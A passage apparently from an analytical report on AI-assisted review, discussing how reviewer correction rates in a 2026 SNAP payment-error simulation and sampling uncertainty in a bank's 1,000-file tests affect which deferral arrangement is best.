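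The range should cover reviewer performance as well as prices. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-assistance payments. The chance that a reviewer corrected a real error flagged by the AI ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, and failed corrections still used review time. At 60 per cent, reviewing only the cases the AI flagged met the target in 17 jurisdictions, while combining this with ordinary review met it in 24.

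Finally, the error counts are uncertain. If the bank tested each arrangement on a different set of 1,000 files, the 15-error difference between free and flag-restricted deferral would have a 95 per cent interval of about −8 to 38. The deferral cost at which the flag becomes the better choice could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.19, instead of exactly 0.075. The deferral cost above which not deferring at all is best could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.6, instead of exactly 0.35. With only 1,000 files per arrangement, the bank could not be confident which arrangement was best at a deferral cost of 0.15, even if everyone agreed on that figure.
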